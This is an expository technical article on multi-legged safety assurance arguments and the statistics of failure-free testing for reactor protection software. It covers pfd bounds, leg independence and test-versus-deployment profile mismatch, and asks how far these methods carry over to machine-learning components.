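# Multi-legged assurance arguments for machine-learning systems when the demand distribution cannot be verified

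## What is a multi-legged assurance argument, and how is it used for protection software?

A multi-legged assurance argument supports a single claim about a system's safety with two or more different lines of evidence, called legs. If an assumption behind one leg is false, another leg may still support the claim. The British nuclear industry has used such arguments for the software that shuts down reactors. One leg is often a long run of tests without a failure. It is an open question whether this method, and the statistics of failure-free testing used with it, can be applied to machine-learning software.

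### Protection systems, demands and learned components

A reactor protection system monitors quantities such as temperature, pressure and neutron flux, but rarely has to act. When a reading leaves the safe range, the system trips the reactor, which means it shuts down the chain reaction. Plant events such as a pipe leak or the loss of grid power trigger this response. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, treat each such event as a demand, an occasion on which the system must respond correctly. The probability of failure on demand, or pfd, is the chance that the system fails on a demand drawn at random from those it meets in use.

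The probability of failure on demand (pfd) is an average over the operational profile, which is the probability distribution of demands in deployment, so it depends on both the system and the profile. Suppose that 90% of demands are losses of grid power, on which the system fails once in 10,000 times, and the other 10% are pipe leaks, on which it fails once in 200. The pfd is then 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.005, or about 0.0006. If the two shares were swapped, the pfd would rise to about 0.0045, even with the same software.

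A program that fails once on a given input will fail on that input every time, but its failures can still be described with probability. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), the report of a study group on nuclear safety, attributes the uncertainty to not knowing which demands will arrive next or which untried demands would expose a fault. The same is true of a trained network whose parameters no longer change.

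Testing also requires an oracle, which is the means of deciding whether a response was correct, such as a specification, a label or a human judge. For a trip system, the oracle is very simple. Every simulated plant event in the test should cause a trip, so the testers check whether the reactor would have tripped.

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour engineers fit to data instead of programming it from a specification. An example is a detector that finds pedestrians in camera images. Developers train a network for this task because nobody can write down which arrays of pixel values show a pedestrian. They collect images, have people label them, and adjust the network's parameters until its outputs mostly agree with the labels. The nearest thing to a specification is a sentence such as "detect every pedestrian within fifty metres", together with the labelled images. But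 the sentence doesn't say what to do about a figure on a poster or a leg behind a van, and the labels give the right answer only for the images that have been labelled. In contrast, engineers can write down the pressure at which a reactor must trip, so there is a definite answer to whether the program implements the trip rule.

In 1998, Littlewood and colleagues advised against using neural networks in high-integrity systems because the networks could behave unpredictably and their recommendations were hard to validate. That advice concerned networks that were tiny by present standards, and its objection about validation has held up better than the rest.

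### What a leg contains, and four ways to pair legs

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, describe a leg as some assumptions, some evidence, and the reasoning that leads from these to a claim held with a certain confidence. Confidence is the probability that the assessor, who might be a regulator, assigns to the claim being true. Doubt is one minus confidence. A single leg supports many pairs of claim and confidence, because evidence that makes an assessor 99% sure of a modest claim will leave them less sure of a stricter one.

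Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, describe two legs in this form. In the testing leg, the claim is that the pfd of the protection software is below 10⁻³ (one failure in a thousand demands), and the evidence is 4,603 test demands without a failure. The assumptions are that the tests represent the demands of real operation and that those demands are statistically independent. In the proof leg, the claim is that the software contains no faults, and the evidence is a mathematical verification that the program implements its formal specification. The assumption is that the specification captures what the engineers wanted. If that is true and the verification is sound, the claim follows with certainty, whereas the testing leg leaves some doubt even when its assumptions hold.

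Bloomfield and Littlewood give two reasons for adding a second leg. First, an assessor may distrust the assumptions of one leg. If the formal specification might be wrong, for example, testing the program against the engineers' original requirements can reveal errors that the proof would miss. Second, when a team cannot do enough testing to reach the confidence it needs, static analysis, which examines the program without running it, may make up some of the difference. How much confidence the second leg adds depends on how doubtful the assumptions of both legs are.

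In practice, they found, people had built two-legged arguments in four quite different ways.

A multi-legged argument can combine a proof with statistical testing. The British Ministry of Defence included this pairing in Def Stan 00-55, its standard for safety-critical software, which appeared in interim form in April 1991 and in a second issue as *Requirements for Safety Related Software in Defence Equipment* (Ministry of Defence, 1997). The two legs make different types of claim. If the goal is a pfd below 10⁻⁴, only the tests address it directly, and the proof serves to raise the assessor's confidence in the number. The legs also interact, because a single test failure of a type that the proof was supposed to rule out completely invalidates the proof leg. *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* (Jolliffe, 2014) reports that the standard became officially obsolete on 29 April 2005 but remained one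 of the most frequently downloaded defence standards.

Another type of two-legged argument combines indirect evidence about the quality of the development process with a direct evaluation of the finished system, as in the argument for the protection software of the Sizewell B nuclear power station. The legs can also be unequal, with one extensive and the other deliberately simple, meant only to cover serious weaknesses in the first. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite the Civil Aviation Authority's rules for software in air traffic equipment as an example.

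In the remaining design, two teams of experts analyse exactly the same evidence without talking to each other. It is doubtful whether this counts as a multi-legged argument. Six years earlier, the study group that Littlewood chaired had warned against confusing independent assessment with separate legs, because the assessors see largely the same evidence. That stricter usage seems better, because a second team can catch a mistake in the first team's reasoning but can't do much about test data that misrepresent the real demands if both teams have to work from those data.

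### The Sizewell B protection system

The Sizewell B nuclear power station has two systems that can trip the reactor. A minister told Parliament that the primary system would be computer-based and protect against all faults, and that the secondary system would not be computerised (Hansard, 1989). According to Littlewood and colleagues, the primary system needed a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻³ and the hard-wired secondary system 10⁻⁴. These figures cover failures to trip the reactor and keep it safe afterwards, while a separate requirement covers unwanted trips. The primary system has four redundant channels, but all four run identical software, so the redundancy does not protect against programming faults.

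The regulator, then the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, handled the software under its Special Case Procedure, which was for items whose technology meant their integrity could not be shown by the usual means. The operator had to demonstrate integrity another way, usually with a multi-legged argument. Software fell under the procedure because no one could predict by analysis that a program would meet a numerical reliability target.

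A learned component would seem to qualify on the same grounds, but it would be hard to supply some of the seven things the inspectorate looked for in such a case. One was a demonstration that the requirements specification was correct and that engineers had refined it correctly into a detailed design. Another was independent verification traceable to that specification.

Later summaries make the Sizewell B legs sound tidier than they were. According to Hansard's *Sizewell B*, the inspectorate sought excellence of production, independent design assessment and comprehensive testing. Littlewood and colleagues add that the independent assessors used different techniques from the supplier's and produced different evidence, so part of their work became a separate leg.

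Bishop and Povyakalo report that engineers put Sizewell B's primary system through 5,000 simulated demands to support the claim of 10⁻³, a little more than the statistics require for 99% confidence. According to the 1998 report, however, the assessors, including the regulator, agreed that the software met 10⁻³ based on the development process, analysis of the product and dynamic testing (running the software on simulated signals). Others thought that testing on statistically representative demands would have given greater confidence in the same figure. The study group could find no objective principle for deciding whether the extra confidence was necessary. Sizewell B is therefore a real case of a multi-legged argument that included a large testing programme, but it is a weak precedent for a regulator accepting a pfd based on a statistical bound.

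Later British projects have linked statistical testing more explicitly to numerical reliability claims. For the UK EPR, a reactor design then under assessment, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Protection System Independent Confidence Building Measures* records a proposal for 5,000 statistical tests on the real equipment and potentially 50,000 on a simulator. *Case Studies in Operation Profile Based Statistical Testing* (Walker, 2024) describes work at the operator EDF Energy that supported a more modest claim, showing with high confidence that the pfd was better than 10⁻². The testing cost roughly £50,000 to £70,000 and took about two years, partly because of the pandemic. Specifying the tests took three to six months, and running and analysing them took about six.

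### How many tests without a failure?

The bound behind these numbers has a short derivation. A system whose true pfd is q passes one randomly drawn demand with probability 1 − q. If test outcomes are independent given q, it passes N demands in a row with probability (1 − q)^N. This probability shrinks as q grows, so a system with a high pfd is unlikely to pass a long test.

Now choose a small number α, the risk of being fooled that the assessor will tolerate, and find the value of q at which a clean run would have exactly that probability:

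(1 − q)^N = α

Any pfd above this q would make the clean run even less likely, so q is the upper bound at confidence level 1 − α. To find how many tests a given claim needs, take logarithms of both sides:

N = ln α / ln(1 − q)

For a pfd of 10⁻³ and a confidence level of 99%, ln 0.01 is −4.60517 and ln 0.999 is −0.0010005. Their ratio is 4,602.87, which rounds up to N = 4,603 tests. For small q the formula simplifies to N ≈ ln(1/α)/q, or 4.6/q at 99% and 3/q at 95%. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates the requirements in this rounded form.

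Littlewood and colleagues mention that each test took about five minutes on the Sizewell B test equipment. The last column below applies that rate to one set of equipment running day and night.

| Claimed pfd below | Failure-free demands, 95% | Failure-free demands, 99% | Running time for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 299 | 459 | 1.6 days |
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 4,603 | 16 days |
| 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 46,050 | 160 days |
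| 10⁻⁵ | 299,572 | 460,515 | 4.4 years |

Making the claim ten times stricter requires ten times as many tests. The study group thought that testing might justify a claim of about 10⁻⁴ for a protection system, at considerable expense, but could not justify claims orders of magnitude stricter. The inspectorate had reached the same limit of 10⁻⁴ for software by considering the whole range of available techniques.

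A reliability claim can still be statistically justified after a failure during the test. Bloomfield and Littlewood give 6,635 successful demands as enough to support a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻³ at 99% confidence despite a single failure. Littlewood and Wright note that the British nuclear industry is stricter and does not accept a failure in test, whatever the statistics allow.

### What does 99% confidence mean?

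There are two ways to read the result of such a test, and people who work with it slide from one to the other.

On the frequentist reading, the pfd is a fixed but unknown number, and the 99% describes the testing procedure. A system with a pfd of 10⁻³ or worse would pass all 4,603 tests at most 1% of the time. Bishop and Povyakalo derive the bound this way. The 99% is not the probability that this particular system has a pfd below 10⁻³.

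But someone deciding whether to switch the system on would like to have that probability, and it is what Littlewood and Wright mean by confidence. To calculate it, the assessor has to start with a prior, a probability distribution over possible values of the pfd before the tests, and update it by Bayes' rule. Bloomfield and Littlewood write the testing leg as a Bayesian statement that, given the 4,603 failure-free demands and true assumptions, the claim has a probability of at least 99%. Ladkin and Littlewood also explain a 99% confidence level as a better than 99-in-100 chance that the condition holds. Neither statement follows from (1 − q)^N = α without a prior.

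The two readings nearly coincide under a uniform prior, where the assessor starts out thinking every pfd between 0 and 1 equally likely. After N tests without a failure, the assessor's doubt that the pfd is below q is (1 − q)^(N+1), so 4,602 tests are needed instead of 4,603. This is a strange prior for a reactor protection system, because it puts the expected pfd at one half before testing starts.

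Other priors give different answers. An assessor might be certain that the pfd is either 0.0009 or 0.0011 and think the two equally likely. A clean run of 4,603 demands has a probability of 1.59% in the first case and 0.63% in the second, so by Bayes' rule the assessor should be only 72% confident that the pfd is below 10⁻³. The example is artificial, and an assessor with good reason to expect a low pfd beforehand could end up more than 99% confident. Still, it shows that two reasonable people can have different confidence after the same test, and that "4,603 tests give 99% confidence" is exact only on the frequentist reading.

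### The five assumptions in IEC 61508

On either reading the calculation holds only under conditions. IEC 61508, the international standard for the functional safety of electronic and programmable systems, attaches five to the case of a system that rarely has to act. As Bishop and Povyakalo report them:

1. The distribution of the test data equals the distribution of demands during operation.
2. As far as the causes of failure go, each test run is statistically independent of the rest.
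3. The testers have an adequate means of noticing every failure.
4. The number of test cases is greater than 100.
5. No failure occurs during the tests.

A reactor protection system does well on most of this list. Operators normally reset it after each trip, so the software starts every demand in the same state, with nothing carried over from the last one. Test results are therefore independent, provided that the testers also draw each demand independently. Failures are easy to detect because the correct response is nearly always a trip. A hundred failure-free tests would support only a pfd of about 4.5% at 99% confidence, so any useful claim requires many times that minimum.

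The engineers hope that no failure occurs during the test, but they cannot assume it. If one does, they correct the software and start the whole test again. This is sound for each version taken by itself, but restarting gives a supplier more chances to pass by luck. If a supplier kept submitting versions with a pfd of exactly 10⁻³, about one in a hundred would pass all 4,603 tests.

Outside the nuclear setting, a machine can carry something over from its previous run even after a reset. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a part of working memory that the Linux kernel deliberately leaves uninitialised at start-up, because its random-number generator takes its starting value from there. They would not accept runs separated by such a reset as independent trials without further argument.

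Matching the tests to operation is difficult even for a reactor. Testers have to include each class of plant event in proportion to how often it will occur. Littlewood and colleagues thought this realistic in principle, because people understand well what demands a reactor safety system can face and how often they occur. But they called it "by no means easy" to build a simulator that reproduces those frequencies. They also warned that many software failures arise in states that the designers had judged impossible, as when the Ariane 5 rocket reused software from Ariane 4 and met launch conditions that the software wasn't designed for.

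Ladkin and Littlewood are stricter still and require the two distributions to be identical, not merely similar. In their example, a special combination of inputs switches some critical software into a maintenance mode, in which it stops performing its normal function. The supplier's operating records will usually omit that combination. A new user whose inputs otherwise match the records, but occasionally include the combination by chance, will see failures that do not appear in the records. Such a mismatch can weaken the bound or invalidate it, depending on which demands were undertested.

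If the system under test were a learned component instead of protection software, running more than a hundred tests would be easy, because a network can process a labelled image in a fraction of a second. Getting through thousands of realistic inputs without a failure would be harder, though the statistical analysis can allow for a few failures if the developers run more tests. It is harder to judge whether anyone knows how often the component will meet each kind of input in use, whether its test results can count as independent when thousands of images may come from the same few hours of driving, and whether whoever marks the test will notice when its answer is wrong.

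## How much does a second leg add when the first leg's assumptions are in doubt?

A run of 4,603 tests without a failure supports 99% confidence in a pfd below 10⁻³ only if the assumptions behind the calculation are true. Bloomfield and Littlewood calculated how much that confidence falls when an assessor is unsure of those assumptions, and how much of the loss a second leg can recover. Their results are upper bounds on doubt and need only elementary probability.

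### One leg with doubtful assumptions

Let α be the doubt that remains about the claim if the assumptions are true, which is 1% after 4,603 tests. Let p be the assumption doubt, the probability that the assumptions are false. The total doubt is then a weighted average:

doubt = (doubt if the assumptions are true) × (1 − p) + (doubt if they are false) × p

The doubt if the assumptions are true is at most α. Nobody knows the doubt if they are false, so Bloomfield and Littlewood take the worst case, in which the claim is certainly false whenever the assumptions are. This gives:

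doubt ≤ α(1 − p) + p

If α and p are both 0.01, the bound is 0.0099 + 0.01, or 0.0199. A 1% doubt about whether the test profile matches the operational profile therefore nearly doubles the doubt about the claim.

Further testing reduces α but not p. Doubling the run to 9,206 tests cuts α to 0.0001, but the bound only falls to 0.0101, and no number of tests will bring it below p. An assessor who wants 99% confidence overall needs 5,291 tests if p is 0.5% and 6,896 if p is 0.9%, but can't reach it with any number of tests if p is 1%.

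Bloomfield and Littlewood's testing leg needs its demands to be both representative and independent, so an assessor with a 5% doubt about each has a p between 5% and 10%, depending on how much the two doubts overlap. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, found the same problem in an argument that an AI model would not help people carry out cyberattacks. To be 95% confident in a fragment with seven components, all of which had to hold, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each.

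A developer with a huge set of labelled images can make α tiny for a learned component, as long as few or none of the tests fail, and p then accounts for nearly all the doubt. If an assessor sees a one-in-five chance that the test images misrepresent what a pedestrian detector will meet on the road, the testing leg can't support more than 80% confidence, however many images the detector gets right. Littlewood (2007), in *Limits to Dependability Assurance*, conjectured that assumption doubt is harder to handle than weak evidence, and learned components fit that conjecture well.

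The bound counts the claim as false whenever the assumptions are false. This is harsh, because a test profile can be slightly wrong while the pfd is still below 10⁻³. So p limits what the argument can demonstrate, but not always what an assessor should believe. An assessor who gave the claim an even chance of being true when the assumptions are false would have a limit of p/2. But they would need a reason for choosing an even chance, and the tests alone can't provide one, because their connection to real operation is in doubt.

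Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply the same decomposition to estimates of catastrophic risk, but they treat the risk under a flawed argument as something to estimate. In their example, the reported probability of a catastrophe is one in a billion. If the argument behind that figure has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed, the overall probability is about one in a million, nearly all of it from the possibility of a flaw.

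A p of 1% does not seem especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received the scrutiny given to the top journals, and they regard retraction rates as a lower bound on serious flaws. Biomedical papers are, however, a distant comparison for a test profile.

### Adding a proof

Now add the proof leg, which makes the claim certain as long as the formal specification is right. There are four possibilities:

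| Testing assumptions | Proof assumptions | Largest possible doubt about the claim |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0 |
| False | True | 0 |
| True | False | α |
| False | False | 1 |

Write p₁ for the assumption doubt of the testing leg, p₂ for that of the proof leg, and r for the probability that both sets of assumptions are false. Only the last two rows contribute any doubt:

doubt ≤ α × (probability that only the proof's assumptions are false) + r

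If the falsity of one leg's assumptions tells the assessor nothing about the other's, then r is p₁p₂ and the bound becomes:

doubt ≤ α(1 − p₁)p₂ + p₁p₂ = p₂ × [α(1 − p₁) + p₁]

The expression in square brackets is the doubt left by the testing leg alone, and p₂ is the doubt left by the proof alone. The combined doubt is their product.

Bloomfield and Littlewood set α, p₁ and p₂ all to 0.1. For a claim of 10⁻³, an α of 0.1 corresponds to 2,302 tests without a failure. Testing alone then leaves a doubt of 0.19 (81% confidence) and the proof alone leaves 0.1 (90% confidence), so together they leave 0.019, or at least 98.1% confidence. This is higher than the 90% that testing would give if its assumptions were certain to hold.

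Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, reach the same rule by considering the scenarios in which a claim would be false. Each leg eliminates some of them, and the remaining doubt is the probability of the scenarios that neither eliminates. In their example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and static analysis gives 90%. If the legs are independent, the doubts of 5% and 10% multiply to 0.5%. If static analysis only eliminates scenarios that testing also eliminates, the doubt stays at 5%.

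Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply the combined 99.5% by the assessor's confidence that the legs are diverse and independent. If this confidence is 90%, the result is 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% from testing alone. That reduction seems too severe if independence is the only thing in question. By their own account, a completely redundant leg still leaves the assessor with the 95% from testing, and applying that figure to the 10% chance that the legs are not independent gives a total of about 99%.

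### When both sets of assumptions are false together

The bound for testing and proof can also be used without assuming independence. The probability that only the proof's assumptions are false is p₂ − r, so:

doubt ≤ α(p₂ − r) + r

With α and p₂ at 0.1, this is 0.01 + 0.9r. Bloomfield and Littlewood work out only the independent case for this pair of legs. The table below, which is not from their paper, applies their bound to other values of r, with both assumption doubts kept at 0.1. Its last column shows the effect of doubling the number of tests.

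| r | Chance that the testing assumptions are false if the proof's are | Doubt after 2,302 tests (α = 0.1) | Doubt after 4,603 tests (α = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 (independent) | 10% | 0.019 | 0.011 |
| 0.05 | 50% | 0.055 | 0.051 |
| 0.10 | 100% | 0.100 | 0.100 |

When r is 0.10, the testing assumptions are false whenever the proof's assumptions are false, so testing adds nothing to the proof. When r is 0.05, adding the tests to the proof still nearly halves the doubt, but doubling the number of tests barely reduces it further. The second leg lowers the minimum doubt from p₁ to r, and more testing cannot reduce it below r.

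The tests matter only when the specification is wrong, because otherwise the proof already establishes the claim. An assessor therefore needs to know how far to trust the tests when the specification is wrong, which may be less than in general. For example, a company that misunderstands where its pedestrian detector will be used may write the wrong requirements and also collect the wrong test images.

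Ord and colleagues describe a similar overlap in a safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider. The analysis argues that any black holes the machine produced would decay rapidly. It also argues that stable ones could be dangerous only if they quickly lost their electric charge, which is unlikely. Both arguments depend on the current understanding of black holes, so they could fail together. A further argument gives some protection if that understanding is wrong, because it relies on astronomical observations. Dangerous black holes would have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

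Independence matters even more when the safety requirement is strict. In *Confidence*, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) examined how doubt about a claimed probability of failure on demand (pfd) affects the chance of failure on the next demand. If an assessor has doubt x that the pfd is below y, the worst case is that the pfd equals y with probability 1 − x and that the system otherwise fails every time. The chance of failure on the next demand is then x + y − xy. To guarantee that this chance is below 10⁻³ using a claim that the pfd is below 10⁻⁴, an assessor needs 99.91% confidence in the claim.

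A testing leg with an assumption doubt of 2% cannot reduce the overall doubt to the allowed 0.0009, however many tests it includes. If the developers run the 46,050 tests that reduce α to 0.01 for a claim of 10⁻⁴, and add a proof that also has an assumption doubt of 2%, the doubt falls to about 0.0006, provided the legs are independent. If the testing assumptions have an even chance of being false whenever the specification is wrong, the doubt is about 0.010, more than ten times the allowed level.

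This calculation also depends heavily on the worst case it assumes. Bloomfield and colleagues mention that an assessor might be sure the claim is wrong by no more than a factor of 100, although they think this is harder to defend. The pfd would then be at most 10⁻² even if the claim were false, and the testing leg alone would be enough, with about a 0.0004 chance of failure on the next demand.

### Two statistical legs

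Learned components seldom come with a specification complete enough for a proof of this type, so an argument with two statistical legs may be a closer comparison. Here even a leg with true assumptions leaves some doubt. Bloomfield and Littlewood make the cautious assumption that two valid legs leave as much doubt as one, which gives:

doubt ≤ α(1 − r) + r

When α and the doubt about each leg's assumptions are all 0.1, a single leg gives 81% confidence. A second leg raises this to 89.1% if the assumptions are independent and to 85.5% if r is 0.05. If r is 0.10, confidence stays at 81%. Reducing r from 0.01, its value under independence, to 0.005 raises confidence only to 89.55%.

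The paper introduces the 85.5% figure through a special case in which the two sets of assumptions can never both be true. That case is impossible with these numbers, because if each set has a 90% chance of being true, there is at least an 80% chance that both are. The figure still holds because the same formula follows from treating two valid legs as one.

That cautious assumption also explains why confidence can't exceed 90%, however diverse the legs are. At the other extreme, Bloomfield and Littlewood suppose that two valid legs make the claim certain, which they call "perhaps unrealistically optimistic". Confidence is then 97.2% for independent legs. If each leg is a separate run of 2,302 tests, the two runs amount to a single run of twice the length, with an α of 0.01, when all the assumptions hold. Overall confidence is then about 96.4%, between the two extremes.

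### How far to trust the numbers

Bloomfield and Littlewood call their formalism tentative, and they do not think an assessor should simply assume independence. If the tests turned out to misrepresent real operation, that would suggest the engineers had not understood the problem well, which would also cast doubt on their specification. Littlewood and Wright are similarly sceptical of claims that two legs, each giving 90% confidence, together give 99%.

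Developers could try to choose assumptions that are unlikely to be false together, and so bring r below p₁p₂. Bloomfield and Littlewood think this might be easier with arguments than with diverse software, because people may understand the weaknesses of arguments better. But each leg would probably have to assume less, and so need more evidence to reach the same confidence. They also mention a study of estimates of physical constants such as the speed of light. For more than a century, the world's physicists were overconfident about the accuracy of these estimates, despite their diversity as a group.

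Bloomfield and Littlewood say the "huge difficulty" is assigning values to all the probabilities in the formulas. The formulas also keep the doubts about assumptions fixed as evidence comes in, even though, as Littlewood notes, a long run without failures could indicate either a faulty oracle or a safe system.

For the testing leg of a learned component, a single value of p also does not distinguish small mismatches from large ones. The assumption that the test profile matches operation is false whether the tests slightly underrepresent pedestrians at night or omit them entirely. In both cases the bound assumes that the claim is false, even though the tests still provide a good deal of information in the milder case.

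## What happens to the confidence bound when deployment demands differ from test demands?

Bishop and Povyakalo worked out how much evidence a run of failure-free tests provides when the test profile only partly matches the operational profile. They sort demands into classes, such as types of plant event, and derive a bound on the pfd for any mix of those classes. The assessor must know how the two profiles differ to use this method.

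### A bound for several classes of demand

The classes have to be disjoint, so that every demand belongs to exactly one of them. For class i, let nᵢ be the number of tests, pᵢ the class's share of deployment demands, and qᵢ the unknown probability that the system fails on a demand from that class. (Here pᵢ is a share of demands, not an assumption doubt.) The pfd in deployment is then:

pfd = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₘqₘ

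If test outcomes are independent, the probability that the system passes every test is:

(1 − q₁)^n₁ × (1 − q₂)^n₂ × … × (1 − qₘ)^nₘ

As with a single class, the assessor rules out any combination of class failure probabilities that would have made a clean run less likely than α. The confidence bound is the highest pfd among the combinations that remain.

Finding this maximum exactly is awkward, because m classes give 2^m − 1 candidate solutions. Bishop and Povyakalo therefore replace each (1 − q)^n with e^(−qn), which is never smaller. This keeps a few combinations that the exact rule would exclude, so the bound may come out too high but never too low. Taking logarithms turns the rule into a simple constraint:

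n₁q₁ + n₂q₂ + … + nₘqₘ ≤ ln(1/α)

The right-hand side sets a limit of 4.6 at 99% confidence or 3.0 at 95%. Raising qᵢ by a small amount δ uses up nᵢδ of that limit and adds pᵢδ to the pfd, so each unit of pfd uses up nᵢ/pᵢ. The worst case, which makes the pfd as high as possible, therefore puts all the failures in the class with the smallest nᵢ/pᵢ, meaning the fewest tests relative to its share of deployment. If qᵢ reaches 1 in that class before the limit is used up, the remainder goes to the class with the next smallest ratio. Bishop and Povyakalo describe this as filling a row of bins in increasing order of nᵢ/pᵢ.

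When the budget runs out in the first bin, the result is:

pfd ≤ max(pᵢ/nᵢ) × ln(1/α)

This happens whenever the worst class has at least ln(1/α) tests, or five at 99% confidence. With fewer tests, the formula still gives a valid upper bound, but it is higher than the one from the bin-filling calculation.

### The scale factor

Write tᵢ for a class's share of the tests, nᵢ/N. If the test and deployment shares match, the formula reduces to ln(1/α)/N, the usual bound for a matched profile. Otherwise the bound grows by the scale factor:

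S = max(pᵢ/tᵢ)

Bishop and Povyakalo interpret S as a loss of relevant tests, because N tests are equivalent to only N/S tests drawn from the deployment profile. Every test from the most underrepresented class still counts, but the assessor has to disregard some tests from the other classes to match the deployment mix. Suppose, in an example that isn't theirs, that people at night make up 5% of a pedestrian detector's test images but 20% of the images it meets on the road, and that no other class is more underrepresented. Then S is 4, so 4,603 failure-free tests are equivalent to about 1,150, and the 99% confidence bound rises from 0.1% to 0.4%.

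The paper's example has 3,000 failure-free tests in five classes. In the example, class 3 then becomes much more common in deployment and class 5 less common.

| Class | Tests | Share of tests | Share of deployment | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 7.8% | 7.8% | 1 |
| 2 | 540 | 18.0% | 18.0% | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.2% | 10.2% | 51 |
| 4 | 720 | 24.0% | 24.0% | 1 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 50.0% | 40.0% | 0.8 |

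When the test and deployment profiles match, the 95% bound is 0.9986 × 10⁻³. After the change, S is 51, so the bound rises to 50.9 × 10⁻³, or about 5%. The 3,000 tests now give roughly the same bound as about 59 tests would with matching profiles.

The exact calculation gives a confidence bound of 40.1 × 10⁻³. A system that fails on 39% of class 3 demands has a one-in-twenty chance of passing all six class 3 tests. If class 3 makes up 10.2% of deployment demands, those failures alone produce a pfd of 4%. The other 2,994 tests can't rule this out, because none of them comes from class 3.

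An assessor who averages over the classes can miss this. Bishop and Povyakalo compare their bound with an earlier formula by Ehrenberger, which adds up pᵢ²/nᵢ over the classes and multiplies the sum by ln(1/α). They report that the formula gives 2.07 × 10⁻³ here, but they apparently left out the factor ln(1/α). Including it gives about 6.0 × 10⁻³, which is still less than a sixth of the true bound.

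### Extra tests for an uncertain profile

An assessor who suspects that class 3 might gain up to 0.1 in probability can ask for 300 more tests in that class (0.1 × 3,000). If class 3 does gain 0.1, its ratio of deployment share to tests is no higher than in the other classes, and the original bound of about 10⁻³ still holds. If another class gains 0.1 instead, the bound rises to about 2.3 × 10⁻³ in the worst case, which is class 1. Adding 300 tests to all five classes preserves the original bound whichever class grows, but increases the total from 3,000 tests to 4,500.

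The confidence bound is most sensitive to errors in the estimated shares of the classes that testers sample least. Bishop and Povyakalo give the example of a scenario with an estimated share of one in a million and an uncertainty of one in ten thousand. If its actual share is as high as that uncertainty allows, the bound increases about a hundredfold. But with 4,600 tests in total, five tests in a rare class prevent this increase as long as the class makes up no more than about 0.1% of demands. Fifty such classes would need at most 250 extra tests.

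This is cheap because the assessor knows that the rare classes are rare. If they know only that no class exceeds a share p_max, every class needs enough tests for the case in which it reaches that limit:

nᵢ = (p_max/target pfd) × ln(1/α)

For example, there might be 1,000 classes, each with at most 1% of deployment demands (these figures are not from the paper). For 99% confidence in a pfd below 10⁻³, the formula gives 46.05, so each class needs 47 tests, or 47,000 in all. That is about ten times the number needed when the shares are known, because the limits add up to 1,000% while the true shares add up to 100%. If the assessor knows nothing about the shares, p_max is 100%, so each class needs 4,606 tests and the total is about 4.6 million.

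For a learned component, it may well be difficult to collect and label 47 suitable examples of each of 1,000 situations, some of which occur once a year. Running the resulting 47,000 tests is comparatively easy.

### Untested classes and changes within a class

The bound holds only if the list of classes is complete. If a class has no tests, the results can't rule out failure on every demand in it, so the class adds its whole share of deployment demands to the bound. An untested class with 1% of deployment demands therefore puts the bound at 1% or more, however many tests the other classes have. With 4,603 matching tests on the other 99% of demands, the 99% confidence bound is about 1.1%.

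This is less drastic than the limit that doubt about the assumptions places on a testing leg, because the loss depends on how common the omitted demands are. If the assessor can show that an omitted class makes up at most one in 100,000 demands, leaving it out adds only 10⁻⁵ to the bound. A developer can also prevent some demands from arising, for instance by not letting a vehicle drive in snow. But if nobody has thought of a class, the assessor has no estimate of its share to put into the formula.

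Each class must also have the same failure probability in deployment as in testing. The class "pedestrian at night" does not meet this condition if the test images come from lit streets and the vehicles later drive on unlit ones. The class may make up the same share of demands, leaving S at 1, but the detector may fail far more often. Plant events also vary within a class, since a pipe leak can be large or small, but engineers understand much better which of those differences affect the trip signal.

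Dividing the classes more finely makes the condition more plausible, but the number of classes soon becomes unmanageable. Twenty yes-or-no factors, such as night, rain or a partly hidden body, give over a million combinations. Testing each combination five times would take more than five million labelled images, and the factors might still leave out whatever makes the detector fail.

Bishop and Povyakalo also extend their formula to programs that the assessor divides by code segment instead of by type of demand. The formula then uses how often each segment runs in operation and how often it ran during the tests. This helps little with a typical image network, which performs the same sequence of operations on every image. The counts would be the same for day and night images, even if the network worked only by day.

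In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that a public authority set an acceptable failure probability and an input domain for an AI system, and that statistical tools then bound the system's failure rate on that domain. One of the tools they use makes small random changes to an input, such as an image, and estimates how often the network's answer becomes wrong. They acknowledge that the reliability of such methods depends on the sampling distribution. A low failure rate under random changes to chosen images supports a claim about deployment only if deployment demands resemble the altered images.

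### Density ratios and covariate shift

Machine-learning researchers study a closely related problem called covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs differs between testing and deployment but the correct answer for each input stays the same. The density ratio of an input is how many times more often it occurs in deployment than in testing. If we treat every possible input as its own class, S is the largest density ratio.

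The bound then has a much shorter derivation, which does not need bins:

pfd in deployment = sum of tᵢqᵢ × (pᵢ/tᵢ) ≤ S × (sum of tᵢqᵢ) = S × pfd on the test profile

A test run with no failures gives an upper confidence bound on the pfd for the test profile, and multiplying that bound by S gives a bound for deployment. The testers must draw their tests at random from the test profile and have a trustworthy value for S, but they don't need to know which class each test belongs to.

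A common use of density ratios is to reweight test results, so that a failure on an input three times as common in deployment as in testing counts three times. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes this for existing test cases, using the modelled frequency of each class. Reweighting does not help much after a run without failures, because the weighted failure rate is zero whatever the weights are, and the density ratios then affect only the confidence bound.

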